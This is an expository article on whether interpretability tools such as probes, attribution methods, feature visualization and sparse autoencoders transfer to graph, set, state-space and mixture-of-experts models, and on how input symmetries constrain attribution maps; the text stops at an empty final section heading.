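# Do interpretability tools survive changes in architecture and input symmetry?

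## The tools, the architectures and the symmetries

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. It has three long-standing families of tools. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to test whether they carry some piece of information. *Attribution* gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to an output. *Feature visualization* builds an artificial input that strongly activates a chosen unit in the network, to show what the unit responds to.

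All three tools matured on convolutional networks, which process images, and transformers, the design behind most large language models. Among other architectures, graph networks take molecules or social networks as input, and set models take unordered collections, such as the points of a 3D scan. State-space models read text through a fixed-size running memory, and mixture-of-experts models send each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. Whether the tools still give correct results on these architectures is unsettled. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list transfer beyond transformers as an open problem. They point out that most of the modern toolkit was developed around three parts of the transformer: attention, the feed-forward layers, and the residual stream, which is the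 running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. They report that researchers have applied a few techniques to state-space models with varying success, but that the field has not yet established which parts of the toolkit depend on the architecture.

This matters in practice because plain transformers are becoming rare among new language models. Of the 23 models in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* dated October or November 2026, 18 use mixture-of-experts layers, five contain recurrent layers (state-space or a close relative), and four have both. The gallery is a curated selection, so the proportions may differ among all new models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes one of the four, Nemotron 3.5 Super, as an open model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for any one token. Raschka lists 40 state-space layers, 40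 expert layers and 8 attention layers in it, so a tool that works by reading attention can read only 8 of its 88 layers. Other groups have adopted the same family of designs. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reuses the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano layout unchanged, with 6 attention layers out of 52.

Interpretability ideas have moved between architectures before, which gives some reason for optimism. Barez and colleagues trace the modern work back to Zeiler and Fergus, who visualized the filters of a convolutional network in 2014, and to others who soon afterwards inspected single neurons in recurrent networks. The search for "circuits", groups of components that jointly produce a behaviour, also began on an image classifier. But researchers rebuilt the methods around transformer parts when they adapted them, and the rebuilt versions do not transfer directly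 back to convolutional networks.

### The tools

Here, $f(x)$ is the output under study (for example, the model's score for "cat"), $x_i$ is one part of the input, and $h$ is a vector of internal activations at some layer.

A linear probe is the formula

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

Researchers run the model on labelled examples, record $h$ each time, and fit $W$ and $b$ to predict the label, such as a word's part of speech, without changing the model's own weights. High accuracy on fresh examples means that a simple classifier can extract the information from $h$, but not that the model uses it.

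Attribution comes in several versions, and four of them cover most of what follows:

- The *gradient*, $a_i = \partial f / \partial x_i$, measures how fast the output changes as part $i$ changes slightly.
- *Input-times-gradient*, $a_i = x_i \, \partial f / \partial x_i$, weights that sensitivity by the size of the part.
- *Integrated gradients*, $a_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar{x} + t(x - \bar{x})\big)\,dt$, adds up gradients along a straight line from a *baseline* $\bar{x}$ to the real input. The baseline is a reference input such as all zeros. The scores sum exactly to $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$.
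- *Deletion* replaces part $i$ with its baseline value and records the drop in output, $a_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \to \bar{x}_i)$. The popular method SHAP averages such drops over many combinations of deleted parts.

These methods disagree even on trivial functions. For example, $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ has an output of 6 at the input $(2, 3)$. The gradient gives scores of 3 and 2. Input-times-gradient gives 6 and 6, as does deletion with a baseline of zero, so both sets of scores sum to twice the output. Integrated gradients from the same baseline gives 3 and 3. With a baseline of $(1, 1)$, integrated gradients gives 2 and 3, while deletion gives 3 and 4. Both methods scored the two inputs equally with the zero baseline, but now score the second higher, although the function is the same. Most people accept a black or grey picture as the baseline for images, but it is much less clear what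 a neutral baseline for a molecule would be.

Feature visualization, also called activation maximization, solves

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, a_u(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big],$$

where $a_u(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit $u$ and $R$ is a penalty on unnatural inputs. The usual method is gradient ascent: start from noise, compute how each pixel should change to raise the activation, take a small step, repeat. Without the penalty, the result on an image network tends to be high-frequency static that excites the unit and means nothing to a person. A common penalty therefore punishes abrupt differences between adjacent pixels.

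A more recent tool changes what the other three operate on. Single units are often *polysemantic*: they respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) gives the standard form:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{dec}}\,z.$$

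Training minimizes $\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and $z_i$ measures how strongly direction $i$ is present. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labels, but someone has to work out what each direction represents after training.

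*Activation patching* serves mainly to check the other techniques. It replaces an internal activation with the corresponding one from another run and measures the change in output. This can test whether a layer where a probe has found information has any effect on the output.

### Six ways to compute

The architectures differ in how they move information between parts of the input. The core updates below omit normalization and other details.

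- Convolution: $h'_u = \sigma\big(\sum_{v} W_v\, h_{u+v}\big)$. The new vector at pixel $u$ is a weighted sum over a small window around it, with the same weights $W_v$ at every pixel.
- Attention: $h'_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, V h_j$. Token $i$ receives a mixture of the vectors at other tokens. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ depend on how well tokens $i$ and $j$ match, and together they form the *attention matrix*.
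- Message passing: $h'_u = \phi\big(h_u, \sum_{v \in \mathcal{N}(u)} \psi(h_u, h_v)\big)$. Each graph node updates its vector from the vectors of its neighbours $\mathcal{N}(u)$. The graph's edges, which are part of the input, determine who the neighbours are.
- Pooled set function: $f(X) = \phi\big(\sum_u \psi(x_u)\big)$. One small network $\psi$ processes every element separately, a sum combines the results, and a second network $\phi$ produces the output. A step that combines element or node vectors into one output is a *readout*; some models use a maximum in place of the sum.
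- State-space recurrence: $s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t$ and $y_t = C_t s_t$. The *recurrent state* $s_t$ has a fixed size. At each token the layer shrinks or rotates the old state, adds something from the new token, and reads the output off the result. In Mamba, the best-known model of this type, the matrices depend on the current token, so the layer can retain some tokens and discard others.
- Routed sum of experts: $y = \sum_{e \in T(x)} g_e(x)\, E_e(x)$. The experts $E_e$ are parallel feed-forward networks. A *router* scores all of them for the token vector $x$, keeps the few with the highest scores, $T(x)$, and weights their outputs by $g_e(x)$.

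The last two are usually layers inside a larger model. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces a transformer's feed-forward layer, and a state-space layer replaces attention. As Raschka explains in *hybrid attention*, designers combine attention with recurrent layers, such as state-space layers, because each has a drawback. Attention stores an entry for every past token, so its memory grows with the text. A recurrent state does not grow, but it cannot keep a separate entry for every earlier token. A typical compromise is three recurrent layers for each attention layer.

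### Symmetry: invariance, equivariance and orbits

Some transformations of an input leave its content unchanged, such as shifting a picture of a cat one pixel to the right. A *symmetry group* is a set of such transformations that includes doing nothing, the inverse of every member, and the result of performing any two members in sequence. All the horizontal and vertical shifts of an image form a group if pixels pushed off one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. All the reorderings of a list also form a group.

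Bronstein and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Deep Learning*, set out the two ways in which a function can respect a group. Let $\rho(g)$ be the matrix that applies transformation $g$ to the input. The function $f$ is *invariant* if

$$f(\rho(g)x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ and } x,$$

and *equivariant* if

$$f(\rho(g)x) = \rho'(g) f(x),$$

where $\rho'(g)$ applies the matching transformation on the output side. Shift the cat picture by one pixel. If the classifier returns exactly the same cat probability, it is invariant. A convolutional layer in the middle of that classifier behaves differently: its whole output map moves by one pixel, which makes it equivariant. (Signal-processing textbooks often call this second property "shift-invariance", which has confused a good many readers.)

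For graphs, the transformation is a renumbering of the nodes. A computer stores a water molecule as a feature matrix $X$, with one row per atom, and an adjacency matrix $A$ that records the bonds. The order of the atoms is arbitrary, and a permutation matrix $P$ reorders them by changing $X$ to $PX$ and $A$ to $PAP^{\top}$. A prediction about the whole molecule should stay the same, so that $f(PX, PAP^{\top}) = f(X, A)$, which is called invariance. The vectors for the individual atoms should also stay the same but appear in the new order, so that $F(PX, PAP^{\top}) = P\,F(X, A)$, which is called equivariance.

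The *orbit* of an input is the set of all versions that the group produces from it. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels under wrap-around shifts, that is up to 50,176 pictures. Three atoms have six orderings, but water's orbit has only three members, with the oxygen first, second or third, because swapping the two hydrogens leaves both matrices unchanged. If $P$ is the swap, then $PX = X$ and $PAP^{\top} = A$, so the equivariance equation becomes $F(X, A) = P\,F(X, A)$. The two hydrogens must therefore have identical vectors at every layer, and no probe on those vectors can distinguish them. Twenty distinguishable nodes have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orderings, so nobody can check a tool on all of them.

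Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Steerable CNNs*, argue against making features invariant from the first layer, because later layers still need to know how local features lie relative to one another; two eyes and a nose make a face only in the right arrangement. They require instead that features change in a predictable linear way when the input is transformed, which is equivariance. Bronstein and colleagues' general plan is likewise a stack of equivariant layers followed by one invariant pooling step. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) restates this plan and derives both convolutional and graph networks from it by changing only the group. Anyone interpreting such a network will therefore find that the features in the middle layers, where most of the interesting activations are, move when the input moves.

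Bronstein and colleagues assign translation symmetry to convolutional networks and permutation symmetry to graph networks, set models and transformers. They include transformers by treating them as graph networks in which every token is connected to every other. This is correct for bare attention, but a working language model usually adds position information and blocks each token from attending to later ones. These changes make the model sensitive to word order, which it needs to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

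Their table does not include state-space models. The nearest entry is the LSTM, an older recurrent network, which they pair with time warping, a stretching or squeezing of the time axis. We can still easily work out a state-space model's symmetries from its recurrence. Reordering the tokens generally changes the state, so the layer has no permutation symmetry. If the starting state is empty and the padding is zeros, delaying the whole sequence by three steps delays the output by three steps, because $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ may depend on the token but not on its index. This is the convolution's shift symmetry, in one dimension. The new feature for an interpretability tool is the recurrence, in which everything the layer retains about the past has to pass through $s_t$.

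Mixture-of-experts models introduce routing, but they bring no new input symmetry either. The router and the experts process one token vector at a time, and an operation applied to every token separately commutes with any reordering of the tokens. The layer therefore preserves the symmetry of the surrounding model. This is only approximately true in implementations that cap the number of tokens per expert, because tokens then compete for places. Renumbering the experts and the router's outputs together also leaves the model's computation unchanged, but this is a symmetry of the weights rather than the input. It makes a label such as "expert 17" arbitrary, so the label does not identify a corresponding expert in a second training run.

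A tool may fail on a new architecture because the inputs have a different symmetry or because the model processes them differently. In graph networks and set models, "position 7" has no fixed meaning. State-space and mixture-of-experts language models take the same ordered text as a transformer but compute the output differently, so node permutations can't explain why a probe fails on Mamba, a state-space model.

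### What each tool takes for granted

Every tool relies on some property of the networks researchers developed it on. These properties seldom appear in the formulas and are easy to overlook while they hold.

| Property | Tools that rely on it | Where it is missing or weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring pixels, with values that vary smoothly | Feature visualization | Graphs, sets, text |
| Positions or coordinates that match across inputs | Probes, SAEs | Graph nodes, set elements, features that rotate with the input |
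| A neutral baseline | Integrated gradients, deletion | Graphs, point clouds |
| A residual stream that carries the relevant information | SAEs and probes on language models | State-space layers, which also carry information in the recurrent state |
| An attention matrix | Attention maps and attributions built on them | State-space layers, set models, most graph networks |
| A fixed path of computation | Activation patching, gradients | Mixture-of-experts layers |

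A probe multiplies coordinate 1 of $h$ by the same weight for every example, so coordinate 1 has to mean the same thing every time. Suppose somebody concatenates the vectors of all the atoms in a molecule and trains a probe on the result. The code runs without an error, but atom 7 in one molecule has nothing to do with atom 7 in the next, and renumbering the atoms changes the probe's output. Language-model SAEs mostly avoid this problem because, as *Latent Terms* (2026) notes, researchers train them on the activations of individual tokens. Only the coordinates within one vector then have to match, and the token's position in the text doesn't matter.

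State-space language models generally have a residual stream, since each block adds its output to a running vector, as a transformer block does. A probe or SAE built for a transformer will therefore run on Mamba with little change. At token $t$, it reads the result of the layer's computation, but the memory that carries earlier tokens forward is inside the layer, in $s_t$, and some of its contents may not affect the output until much later.

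Routing undermines the idea that two runs of a model are comparable step by step. The derivative of a routed layer treats the selected experts as fixed, so it doesn't capture the jump in output when a slightly different token vector brings in another expert. Barez and colleagues describe a related problem with patching. A patched activation may change which experts later layers select, so the measured effect mixes the activation's own contribution with the effect of the changed route. Routing also allows more than $10^{38}$ different expert selections in a single layer of Nemotron 3.5 Super, which sends each token to 22 of 512 experts.

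### Three questions for every tool

A tool must first be able to run on the network. Gradient methods nearly always can, since any network trained by gradient descent supplies gradients. Attention maps need an attention matrix, and gradient ascent needs an input that can change a little at a time, which a word or a chemical bond cannot. A tool can also run without giving meaningful results, as the probe on concatenated atoms shows.

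The next question is whether a tool's output respects the model's symmetry. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, argue that a faithful explanation of an invariant model has to agree with the invariance. If a classifier gives a shifted image of a cat exactly the same score as the original, the map of important pixels should shift with the cat. They tested attribution and other methods on convolutional, graph and set models, and some failed. Researchers can run this test without knowing the right explanation, because they only need to compare the explanations for two versions of one input.

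The last question is whether the tool's output is *faithful*, meaning that it matches what the model actually computes. Failing the symmetry test on an exactly invariant model counts against faithfulness, but passing it proves very little. An attribution method that gives every pixel a score of 1 passes, and so does an edge detector, whose outlines move with the image and look convincing even though it never uses the model's weights. Barez and colleagues cite work in which some published attribution methods were also insensitive to the model's parameters. Similarly, a probe can find information that the model never uses, and an SAE can reconstruct an activation accurately through a different computation from the model's. Testing faithfulness requires deleting the part of the input, or patching the activation, identified as important in the explanation, and measuring whether the model's output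 changes as predicted.

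## Why attribution maps should move with the input, and when they do not

The attribution maps of an exactly invariant model should move with the input. Raw gradients do this automatically for all the symmetries that matter here. Most other methods do it only when the baseline and the kind of transformation are suitable. These conditions follow from a few lines of algebra. Experiments largely agree with them, and the surprising results come from models that are only approximately invariant.

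### The gradient rule

Suppose $f(\rho(g)x) = f(x)$ for every input $x$. The two sides are the same function of $x$, so they have the same gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient of the left side is $\rho(g)^{\top}$ times the gradient of $f$ at the transformed point:

$$\rho(g)^{\top}\,\nabla f(\rho(g)x) = \nabla f(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla f(\rho(g)x) = \rho(g)^{-\top}\,\nabla f(x).$$

The matrix on the right is the inverse transpose of $\rho(g)$. For a shift, a reordering or a rotation, the transpose of $\rho(g)$ is its inverse, so the inverse transpose equals $\rho(g)$ itself and the gradient moves exactly as the input does.

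When the symmetry is a stretch, however, a gradient map may not move with the input. The function $f = x_1x_2$ does not change if $x_1$ doubles and $x_2$ halves. At $(3, 4)$ its gradient is $(4, 3)$. The stretch takes that point to $(6, 2)$, where the gradient is $(2, 6)$. An equivariant map would have stretched the scores in the same way, giving $(8, 1.5)$. The output is 12 at both points, but the larger score moves from the first coordinate to the second.

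An older principle leads to the same demand for equivariance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, requires that two networks with equal outputs on all inputs receive identical attributions. Adding a step that reorders the atoms before an invariant graph network leaves the output unchanged on every molecule, so the combined network must receive the same attributions as the original. But its attributions should also match those of the original network on the reordered molecule, mapped back to the original order. Both conditions can hold only if the attributions are equivariant.

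Gradients satisfy this principle because the chain rule gives the same derivative whichever intermediate steps are used to compute it. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) do not satisfy it, because they pass the output score backward through the network using a fixed rule for each type of layer. Their equivariance therefore depends on how the individual layers behave.

### Baselines and coordinates

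Integrated gradients multiplies the difference $x - \bar{x}$ between input and baseline, coordinate by coordinate, by the average gradient along the line joining them. If the group leaves the baseline unchanged, so that $\rho(g)\bar{x} = \bar{x}$, then transforming the input to $\rho(g)x$ changes the difference to $\rho(g)(x - \bar{x})$. Every point on the line also moves by $\rho(g)$, and so does the average gradient. With any other baseline, the new line is not the image of the old one, so this argument does not apply.

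*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows the effect with $f = x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$. Integrated gradients gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ from the baseline $(0, 0)$ but $(0, 1)$ from the baseline $(1, 0)$. Swapping the two coordinates changes neither the function nor the input, so the unequal scores come entirely from the baseline, which the swap changes to $(0, 1)$. The unequal scores are still correct as a comparison with $(1, 0)$, since only $x_2$ differs between that baseline and the input.

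An all-zeros baseline is always safe, because a matrix maps zero to zero. A uniform grey picture is safe under wrap-around shifts, and a molecule in which every atom has the same feature vector is safe under renumbering. The average training photo is not safe under shifts if objects tend to be in the centre. A baseline computed from the input, such as a blurred copy, also works as long as it moves with the input.

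Adding a constant to every pixel moves the zero baseline, which multiplying by a matrix cannot do. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans et al., 2017) compares two networks that make the same predictions, one on the original images and the other on the shifted ones. The two networks' gradients were the same, but their input-times-gradient maps differed because the shifted input includes the added constant, which is then multiplied by the gradient. For integrated gradients, whether the maps matched depended on the reference point.

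Deletion has the same requirement. Suppose a reordering moves part $j$ to place $i$. If the baseline has equal values in places $i$ and $j$, deleting place $i$ from the reordered input gives the same result as deleting part $j$ first and then reordering. Reordering does not change an invariant model's output, so part $j$ keeps the same score after it moves.

There is a further condition, which concerns the multiplication. Multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate and then reordering gives the same result as reordering both and then multiplying. This fails for rotations, which mix coordinates. Squared length, $f = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, is invariant under rotation about the origin, and a rotation takes $(3, 4)$ to $(5, 0)$:

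| Score | At $(3, 4)$ | At $(5, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $(6, 8)$ | $(10, 0)$ |
| Input-times-gradient | $(18, 32)$ | $(50, 0)$ |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | $(9, 16)$ | $(25, 0)$ |
| Deletion of one coordinate, zero baseline | $(9, 16)$ | $(25, 0)$ |
| Input-times-gradient, summed | $50$ | $50$ |

The gradient rotates correctly, but input-times-gradient does not. Rotating $(18, 32)$ would give $(36.4, 4.8)$, which is not what the method returns at the new point. The sum of its scores stays at 50 because it is the inner product of the point and the gradient, and rotating two vectors together doesn't change their inner product. Deleting the whole point by moving it to the origin also gives 25 before and after the rotation. So for a molecule in three dimensions, separate scores for each atom's $x$, $y$ and $z$ depend on the molecule's arbitrary orientation, but a single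 total per atom does not.

Rotating a photograph by 90° only moves its pixels to new places, but rotating it by 45° also blends neighbouring pixels.

### Ties

Some symmetries map an input to itself, as swapping the hydrogens of water does. If $\rho(g)x = x$, the equivariance of an attribution method $e$ gives

$$e(x) = e(\rho(g)x) = \rho(g)\,e(x),$$

so the transformation must leave the scores $e(x)$ unchanged too. Carbon dioxide is a carbon atom between two oxygens, which are interchangeable in the same way. Every equivariant attribution method must therefore give the two oxygens equal scores. If an explainer reports that one oxygen matters more, the preference cannot have come from the model. It came from a random starting point, say, or from the order of the atoms in a file.

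This matters for molecules because most are symmetric, while photographs rarely are. Xu, Tao and Tan (2026), in *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, computed the exact symmetries of 4,337 molecules in Mutagenicity, a standard dataset for testing explanations of graph networks, and found at least one nontrivial symmetry in 93.4% of them.

The next test used 25 molecules from the smaller MUTAG dataset that contain two interchangeable nitro groups (a nitrogen with two oxygens attached). Integrated gradients gave the two groups equal total scores, as the algebra requires. But chemists usually see a short list of the highest-scoring bonds, not the full set of scores. With a list of ten bonds, 6 of the 25 explanations included one nitro group and left out the other. In each of these cases, the mirror-image explanation fit the model equally well,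 and the order of an array determined which group was listed. The sample is small, so the exact rate is uncertain, with a confidence interval of roughly 12% to 43%.

GNNExplainer, a popular method that searches for a small subgraph sufficient for the prediction, broke ties earlier, when it assigned scores. In one molecule it gave 3.515 to one nitro group and 1.198 to an equivalent one, although the model's outputs on the two corresponding subgraphs were bit-for-bit identical. The method optimizes a mask over the edges, and the optimizer need not stop at the symmetric solution.

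Researchers usually want a single explanation that is as small as possible and consistent with the symmetry. Xu and colleagues prove that this is sometimes impossible. Suppose the symmetry swaps a molecule's two nitro groups, and either group alone is enough for the model to predict that the molecule causes mutations. The smallest explanation then includes only one group, so it cannot treat the two alike. Xu and colleagues propose always listing interchangeable bonds together, which makes some explanations slightly longer. On MUTAG this added 0.43 bonds per explanation on average and took about a tenth of a millisecond, which seems well justified.

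The relevant symmetry is that of the model's input, which may be larger than the symmetry a chemist would recognize in the molecule. The graph network in these experiments received atoms and connections but not bond types, so it could not distinguish the two oxygens in a nitro group, which the dataset draws with different bonds. On average, 16.2% of the bonds in a MUTAG molecule were in groups that the network had to treat identically but that the dataset's annotations would have split. A network that also received bond types could separate 99.7% of such atom pairs on MUTAG, but only 13.9% on Mutagenicity, where the distinction was apparently less useful for the task.

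### Testing twelve methods against the symmetry

Crabbé and van der Schaar turned the requirement into a measurement in 2023. Their equivariance score compares the explanation of each transformed input with the transformed explanation of the original:

$$\mathrm{Equiv}(e, x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} s\big[\,e(\rho(g)x),\; \rho'(g)\,e(x)\,\big].$$

Here $|G|$ is the number of transformations in the group and $s$ measures similarity. The invariance score, for explanations that should not change, is the same formula without $\rho'(g)$. In both scores, $s$ is cosine similarity for numerical explanations, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and the fraction of matching entries for yes-or-no explanations. A perfect score is 1 in either case.

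Cosine similarity ignores overall size, so doubling every score does not change it. Values below 1 can also overstate agreement, since two unrelated maps of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a similarity of about 0.75. For some inputs, the group contains more than $10^{32}$ reorderings. For groups this large, the researchers averaged over 50 random transformations per input. They calculate that with 1,000 test inputs, the chance of an error above 0.02 in the average score is below one in ten thousand.

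They applied the scores to three sorts of explanation. Besides attribution, they tested *example importance*, which ranks training examples by their relevance to a prediction, and *concept-based* explanations, which use a probe to decide whether a human concept such as "shoe" is present. Moving a shoe does not change which training pictures are relevant or whether there is a shoe, so these two should be invariant. For an exactly invariant model, they proved the following guarantees:

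| Explanation | Computed from | Should be | Guaranteed if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Gradients and a baseline | Equivariant | The group only reorders coordinates and leaves the baseline unchanged |
| Attribution | Deletion | Equivariant | Same conditions |
| Example importance | The model's loss | Invariant | No further condition |
| Example importance | Internal activations | Invariant | The activations come from an invariant layer |
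| Concept-based | Internal activations | Invariant | The activations come from an invariant layer |

The loss-based guarantee holds because methods such as influence functions estimate how training on one example affects the loss on another, and an invariant model has the same loss on an input and its transformed version. These methods also differentiate with respect to the weights, so the model must stay invariant when its weights change slightly. Networks that are invariant by construction meet this condition, but those that learned their invariance from examples may not.

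The experiments covered seven datasets:

| Data | Model | Transformations | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrocardiograms, 187 time steps | Convolutional network | Shifts in time | 1,000 |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | Graph network | Node reorderings | 433 |
| ModelNet40 (clouds of 1,000 points) | Deep Set, a pooled set function | Point reorderings | 1,000 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | Bag-of-words network | Word reorderings | 500 |
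| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) | Convolutional network | Horizontal and vertical shifts | 500 |
| CIFAR100 and STL10 (photographs) | Wide residual network | Quarter turns and reflections | 500 each |

The first five models are exactly invariant, so any score below 1 on them is a fault in the explanation. Two attribution methods repeatedly scored below 1: Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients over randomly drawn baselines, and feature permutation, which replaces part of the input with values from other examples. Every other attribution method tested on the molecules and point clouds scored about 1.

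Some individual failures were severe. For five clothing images that the researchers selected as illustrations, a shift barely changed the prediction, but the similarity between the Gradient SHAP maps before and after it was between 0.06 and 0.21.

Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute both failures to the random baselines, but the algebra suggests a more specific cause. If the group leaves the distribution of baselines unchanged, the average over all possible draws is equivariant and only a finite sample can fail to be, so more draws would fix the problem. More draws would not help if the group changes the distribution, for example if the baselines are photographs with the object in the centre.

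Among the example-based methods, influence functions and TracIn, which use the loss, were invariant throughout. SimplEx and representation similarity, which compare activations, were invariant only on the model's invariant layers. Concept probes were also invariant on those layers but not on equivariant layers, where the activations move with the input.

These models were small even for 2023, and none was a transformer. The graph network had five message-passing layers of width 32. But the conclusion for graph networks has held up well. Xu and colleagues have since measured the same property on three graph architectures, including one with attention. The scores of interchangeable parts differed by about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ for gradient-based explainers, which is rounding error, and by between 0.14 and 0.17 for GNNExplainer.

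### When the model is only nearly invariant

Most image models in use are only approximately invariant. The architecture of the photograph classifiers in the 2023 experiments strongly favours invariance to rotations and reflections, but the classifiers can depart from it during training. Crabbé and van der Schaar tracked one of them during training and found that its output stayed almost invariant while the equivariance of its gradient fell sharply.

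They saw the same pattern in convolutional networks after replacing the final pooling step with one that keeps positions separate. Training on randomly shifted examples made such a network nearly invariant again, but its attribution maps still failed to move properly with the input. They warn that a method that is robust on an invariant model may not be robust on a nearly invariant one.

Unless invariance is exact, it limits the differences between outputs but not between gradients. For example, adding the term $0.01\sin(1000\,x_1)$ to an invariant function changes the output by at most 0.01, too little to show up in an accuracy test, but changes the slope by up to 10.

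Loss-based methods were affected much less. When the STL10 model was tested on images from another collection, influence functions and TracIn both scored 0.99 for invariance. Integrated gradients scored 0.87 for equivariance, DeepLift 0.85 and Gradient SHAP 0.81.

Crabbé and van der Schaar expect a faithful explanation of a nearly invariant model to keep a high score, and they describe the low scores as a failure of the attribution methods. But the methods may not be at fault. The gradient is by definition the model's local slope, so if the slope breaks the symmetry, an accurate gradient map will break it too. The mistake is then to infer from the slope which part of the picture is important. A low score counts against the explainer if the model is exactly invariant, but if the model is only nearly invariant, either the explainer or the model could be responsible.

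A later test suggests that the choice of method still matters. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) developed a version of LRP for vision transformers that mix several kinds of attention. They prove that its maps are equivariant if every layer commutes with the transformation and the output is invariant. Swin-T, a widely used model that attends within small windows, does not quite meet these conditions because its windows are fixed to the image frame. After shifts by a whole number of windows, its forward pass drifted by 0.07. The new method's maps still had a rank correlation of about 0.90 with the shifted originals, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for gradient maps, and agreement fell as the drift grew.

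This is probably because the method treats attention weights as constants when it works backward. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point by splitting the derivative of a transformer layer into two terms. The first is the transformation the layer applies to this particular input. The second describes how that transformation would change if the input changed slightly, and it can dominate the sum and amplify tiny perturbations. Both methods drop the second term, which makes the maps steadier, but the scores no longer measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

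### Averaging over the group

Any explanation can be made to respect the symmetry by computing it for all versions of the input and averaging. For explanations that should be invariant, Crabbé and van der Schaar define

$$e_{\text{inv}}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} e(\rho(g)x).$$

Averaging an explanation over every transformation in a symmetry group makes it invariant, because starting from a transformed input only changes the order of the terms. In tests on concept probes for electrocardiograms and clothing, the invariance score rose steadily with the number of transformations averaged and reached 1 when the average covered the whole group. For a probe with yes-or-no answers, the average is the fraction of the input's transformed versions in which the probe detects the concept. The paper describes averaging as a second-best solution, for use when no method with built-in invariance is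 available.

Attribution maps need an extra step. Each map has to return to the original position before averaging, or the important regions would smear across the picture:

$$e_{\text{eq}}(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \rho(g)^{-1}\, e(\rho(g)x).$$

If $e$ is the gradient and the group consists of shifts, permutations or rotations, this has a neat consequence. Each term in the sum is the gradient of $f(\rho(g)x)$ with respect to $x$, so the whole average is the gradient of

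$$F(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} f(\rho(g)x).$$

Averaging changes nothing when the model is exactly invariant, because $F$ is then the same function as $f$. If $f$ is only nearly invariant, the averaged map is an exact explanation of $F$, which is a different model. $F$ may well be the better model. *Group Averaging for Physics Applications* (2025) recommends the same kind of averaging, with outputs transformed back where necessary, to improve trained simulators of physical systems. But someone who has deployed $f$ and wants to find its weaknesses would get a map with the asymmetries averaged out.

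Recent attribution methods use the idea more loosely. Wróbel and colleagues make 50 copies of an image with small rotations and added noise, compute a map for each copy, undo the rotation on each map, and average the results. On one vision transformer, DeiT-III, the highest-scoring location fell inside the object in 65.8% of tests, compared with 53.8% for the best earlier method. On another, ViT-B, the gain was less than two percentage points, and a second measure of localization got worse. The complete method also drops the derivative term, so these figures do not isolate the effect of averaging. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of copies.

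*Playing the network backward* (2026) offers an optional smoothing step that takes a similar average over 50 random combinations of flips, small shifts and rotations of up to 10°. The paper does not claim exact equivariance, because these transformations do not form a group, since two 10° rotations make a 20° rotation, which is outside the allowed range.

For large groups, frame averaging is an alternative that takes less computation. It computes a few standard orientations for each input and averages over only those. *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (2026) describes the method for predictions and warns that it can make a continuous model discontinuous. If it does, an explanation built this way could change abruptly between two almost identical molecules because their standard orientations differ.

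### Perfect scores for uninformative maps

Maps that ignore the model, such as a constant map, can get a perfect equivariance score of 1. An equivariant attribution method stays equivariant when every sign is reversed, even though this presents evidence for a prediction as evidence against it. Integrated gradients also scores 1 on an untrained graph network, because the architecture and baseline guarantee equivariance regardless of the learned weights.

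Other common tests also miss some failures. Nishankar and colleagues found that a blob fixed at the center of the frame, whatever the image, scores extremely well on tests that check whether a map's highest point falls on the object, because the objects in standard datasets are large and central. The symmetry test would catch this map because the blob doesn't move when the image shifts.

Deletion is a more direct check of faithfulness, but it works poorly on modern vision transformers. In the same experiments, masking an important region often barely changed the prediction, and the most common deletion-based score was indistinguishable from noise for every method. The researchers instead checked whether the attribution scores added up to the output and agreed with sampled Shapley values, the averages over many deletions that SHAP approximates.

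Repeatability is no better as evidence. Xu and colleagues compared ways of choosing between tied bonds. Always taking the bond that came first in the file gave a perfect stability score of 1, while choosing at random gave 0.80, although the explanations were equally good.

Equivariance has also become a training target. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) describes training an image classifier so that its attribution maps move correctly with the picture. The aim is for the model to rely on the same evidence wherever it appears. Such training might improve the classifier, but it would make a high equivariance score much weaker evidence about the classifier's explanations, because it rewards that score directly.

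## Probes and sparse autoencoders on features that rotate or permute

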